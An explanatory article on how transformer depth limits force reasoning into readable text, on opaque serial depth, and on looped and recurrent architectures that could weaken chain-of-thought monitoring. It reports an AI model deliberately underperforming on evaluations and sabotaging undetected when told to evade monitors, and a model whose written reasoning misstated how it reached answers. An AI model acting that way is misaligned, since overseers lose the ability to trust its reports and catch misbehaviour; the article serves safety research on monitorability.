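The cup problem is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits may grow deeper in proportion to $\log n$. No fixed transformer can solve it in one pass for lists of every length unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, which most complexity theorists doubt.

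These results assume that numerical precision grows with $\log n$. The third row also requires a slightly unusual normalization, in which each block can apply a linear map to the stream before normalizing it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that written steps also help when precision is fixed, and that about $n$ steps are still enough to simulate any finite automaton.

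These theorems concern expressive power on inputs of unlimited length, so they don't establish the number of swaps at which a particular 60-layer model must fail.

### From limited depth to readable reasoning

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, see an opportunity for AI safety here. If a model has to write down its reasoning on hard tasks, people or other models can read it and look for signs of misbehaviour. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, formalize the argument, which rests on four premises:

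1. In a transformer, results from late layers can return to early layers only as tokens.
2. A chain of computation longer than one pass must therefore go through tokens.
3. Some hard tasks need such chains.
4. The tokens mean roughly the same to the model as to people, because it learned to use them by predicting human text.

If all four premises hold, a model that succeeds at one of these tasks must leave readable traces of how it did so. The first two premises come from the architecture and the third from the task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning under uncertainty, which no shallow circuit can solve in general if widely believed conjectures are true. The fourth premise comes from the training data, and it weakens if later training rewards useful text even when it departs from human language.

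To compare architectures, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define *opaque serial depth* as the longest chain of elementary operations that doesn't pass through anything readable, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. An operation may combine only two numbers, so adding up $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ levels. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens:

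$$L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\big)$$

With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens, this gives $60\times(52+17+17)=5{,}160$. Doubling the width adds only 240, whereas doubling the layers doubles the total. Depth therefore grows slowly with model size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper limits of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, so the larger model has about 27 times as many parameters but a depth limit only 2.6 times as high. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

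The measure depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as readable if the model first learned them from material that people can understand, and if nobody has since added new kinds of output or changed the model to treat tokens as another kind of data. Tokens still count as readable after ordinary reinforcement learning, even if it garbles the text. Developers can therefore calculate the depth before training a model, but a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the model's reasoning.

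### What the text can leave out

A few thousand operations in a row may be enough for a lot of unwritten reasoning. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from September 2026, quotes the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who asked experts on circuit complexity and was told that limiting depth helps only if the limit is very low. The cups example shows why, since ten rounds are enough for 1,000 swaps. The post also cites an estimate that having 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of the tasks a model can complete without writing anything, though its author has little confidence in the exact number.

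Models can reason in several steps without writing them down. Llama, for example, identifies a state before naming its capital, and *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes similar findings by Anthropic for Claude 3.5 Haiku. This matters for safety because a harmful decision may take much less reasoning than a hard mathematical problem.

Written reasoning can also misrepresent the computation. When Anthropic gave the same Claude model a difficult problem and a suggested answer, the model appeared in its text to check the answer, but its internal activity showed it working backwards from the suggestion. Without a suggestion, the model described using a calculator but had actually guessed. The architecture forces information through tokens but doesn't determine what they mean, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer could in principle hide a computation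 in ordinary-looking text.

In practice, reading a model's written reasoning still helps. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and final answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cite stress tests in which models struggled to avoid a monitor's notice on tasks they could do only by writing out their reasoning.

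Training also affects how easily a model can be monitored. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail: the text lacks the relevant information, readers can't understand it, or they understand it and still predict the wrong behaviour. The depth argument applies only to the first. The paper also reports that training models specifically to be easier to monitor worked in several settings, so two models with the same opaque depth can differ considerably in how much their text reveals.

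### Looped transformers and hidden vectors

A *looped transformer* runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. If $p$ layers come before the loop, $k$ layers repeat $d$ times, and $l$ layers come after it, the model stores $p+k+l$ layers but executes $p+kd+l$ (*LoopCD*, 2026). Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, has two layers before the loop, four inside it and two after it. It stores eight layers but executes 132 when the loop runs 32 times.

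Other designs send information back to the early layers without writing a token. In *continuous chain of thought*, which Meta's COCONUT uses, the final hidden vector becomes the input at the next position. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, so a vector of thousands of numbers can pass on much more, but nobody can read the vector directly. The table compares designs with 60 layers and 1,000 tokens or hidden vectors.

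| Design | Longest chain without readable text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 60 layers |
| Looped transformer, four passes through every layer | 240 layers |
| Recurrent layers that pass a memory from token to token | About 1,060 steps |
| Continuous chain of thought | About 60,000 layers |
| Unreadable memory that persists between conversations | No fixed limit |

Hidden vectors can be at least partly readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a whole passage and improves it over many steps, passing vectors from one step to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that the model keeps most of the transparency of written reasoning, partly because one component pushes those vectors towards the embeddings of actual words. According to the paper, a different design, or much more training that rewards only the final result, could make the vectors far harder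 to read.

### What looping favours

An ordinary transformer can compute anything a looped one can with the same number of executed layers, because its separate layers can have identical weights. If the looped one learns better from the same data, it must be because training finds different solutions. Looping should favour methods that repeat one step, such as fitting a line by reducing the error a little at a time, because a looped transformer learns that step once instead of having to learn it again in every layer.

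Experiments on small tasks support this. According to the primer *Looped Transformers*, Yang and colleagues found that shared weights help transformers learn such iterative procedures with far fewer parameters. *Looped World Models* (2026) cites a looped model that matched a standard transformer at learning from examples in its prompt with under 10% of the parameters. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) also lists length generalization as a strength. It is less clear whether language models benefit in the same way. A commenter on the September forum post found no claim that looped language models learn better than unlooped ones of equal executed depth, only a claim that they use memory more efficiently.

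*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) points out that each pass through the loop updates every position at once, so a model could combine several steps of reasoning in one pass, as in the fast method for the cups. An analyst therefore can't assume that the state after the third pass holds the third intermediate result.

In many of the trained looped models that *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) examined, the state settled into a cycle, following nearly the same path on every pass, and each layer's attention pattern stopped changing between passes. Each pass also went through the same stages as an entire ordinary model. This repetition should make the models easier to study, since an explanation of one pass may cover the others. It also suggests that passes can add little new reasoning once the cycle is stable.

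*From Growing to Looping* (2026) found that looped models rely more on their late layers than ordinary models do. Swapping a single layer badly hurt a model made entirely of one repeated block, though ordinary transformers usually tolerate such swaps.

### Looping in leading models

In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in GPT-6 Astra. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the technique applies to only part of the model and that OpenAI researchers said they had limited it to keep the reasoning legible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, Astra is still much closer to an ordinary transformer than to continuous chain of thought. But Sheffield and colleagues estimate that even a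 doubling of depth would equal years of normal scaling, because depth has grown so slowly.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in code and infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, as one would expect from the depth argument.

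It is unclear whether looping caused the decline. Gizmodo reports that Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, attributes it to greater intelligence rather than the architecture. Raschka notes that extra passes might reduce the need for written steps, but that a larger model would have the same effect. Sheffield and colleagues think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause. Astra and Sol probably differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to settle the question. A better test would run one looped model with different numbers of passes and measure how much its text reveals about its reasoning each time.

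Some critics worry more about future increases in the number of passes. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, pointed out that a company might train a looped model, release it with few passes, and later add more with little extra work. Huginn can use 64 passes, although its training averaged 32. But larger looped models have used fewer. The forum post's AI-written literature summary lists four passes for Ouro and two for Loopie, the largest at 20 billion parameters. Nanbeige 4.2 runs its 22 layers twice.

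Kimi K3 gains depth in another way, through recurrent layers, which Sheffield and colleagues find somewhat concerning. They still consider a switch to long chains of hidden vectors a future possibility, though outsiders can't calculate the depth of closed models. At least one project is trying to move more reasoning into written text. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes varying how much computation the model uses and training it to write out more of its thinking, but so far it has only preliminary results from a small volunteer effort.
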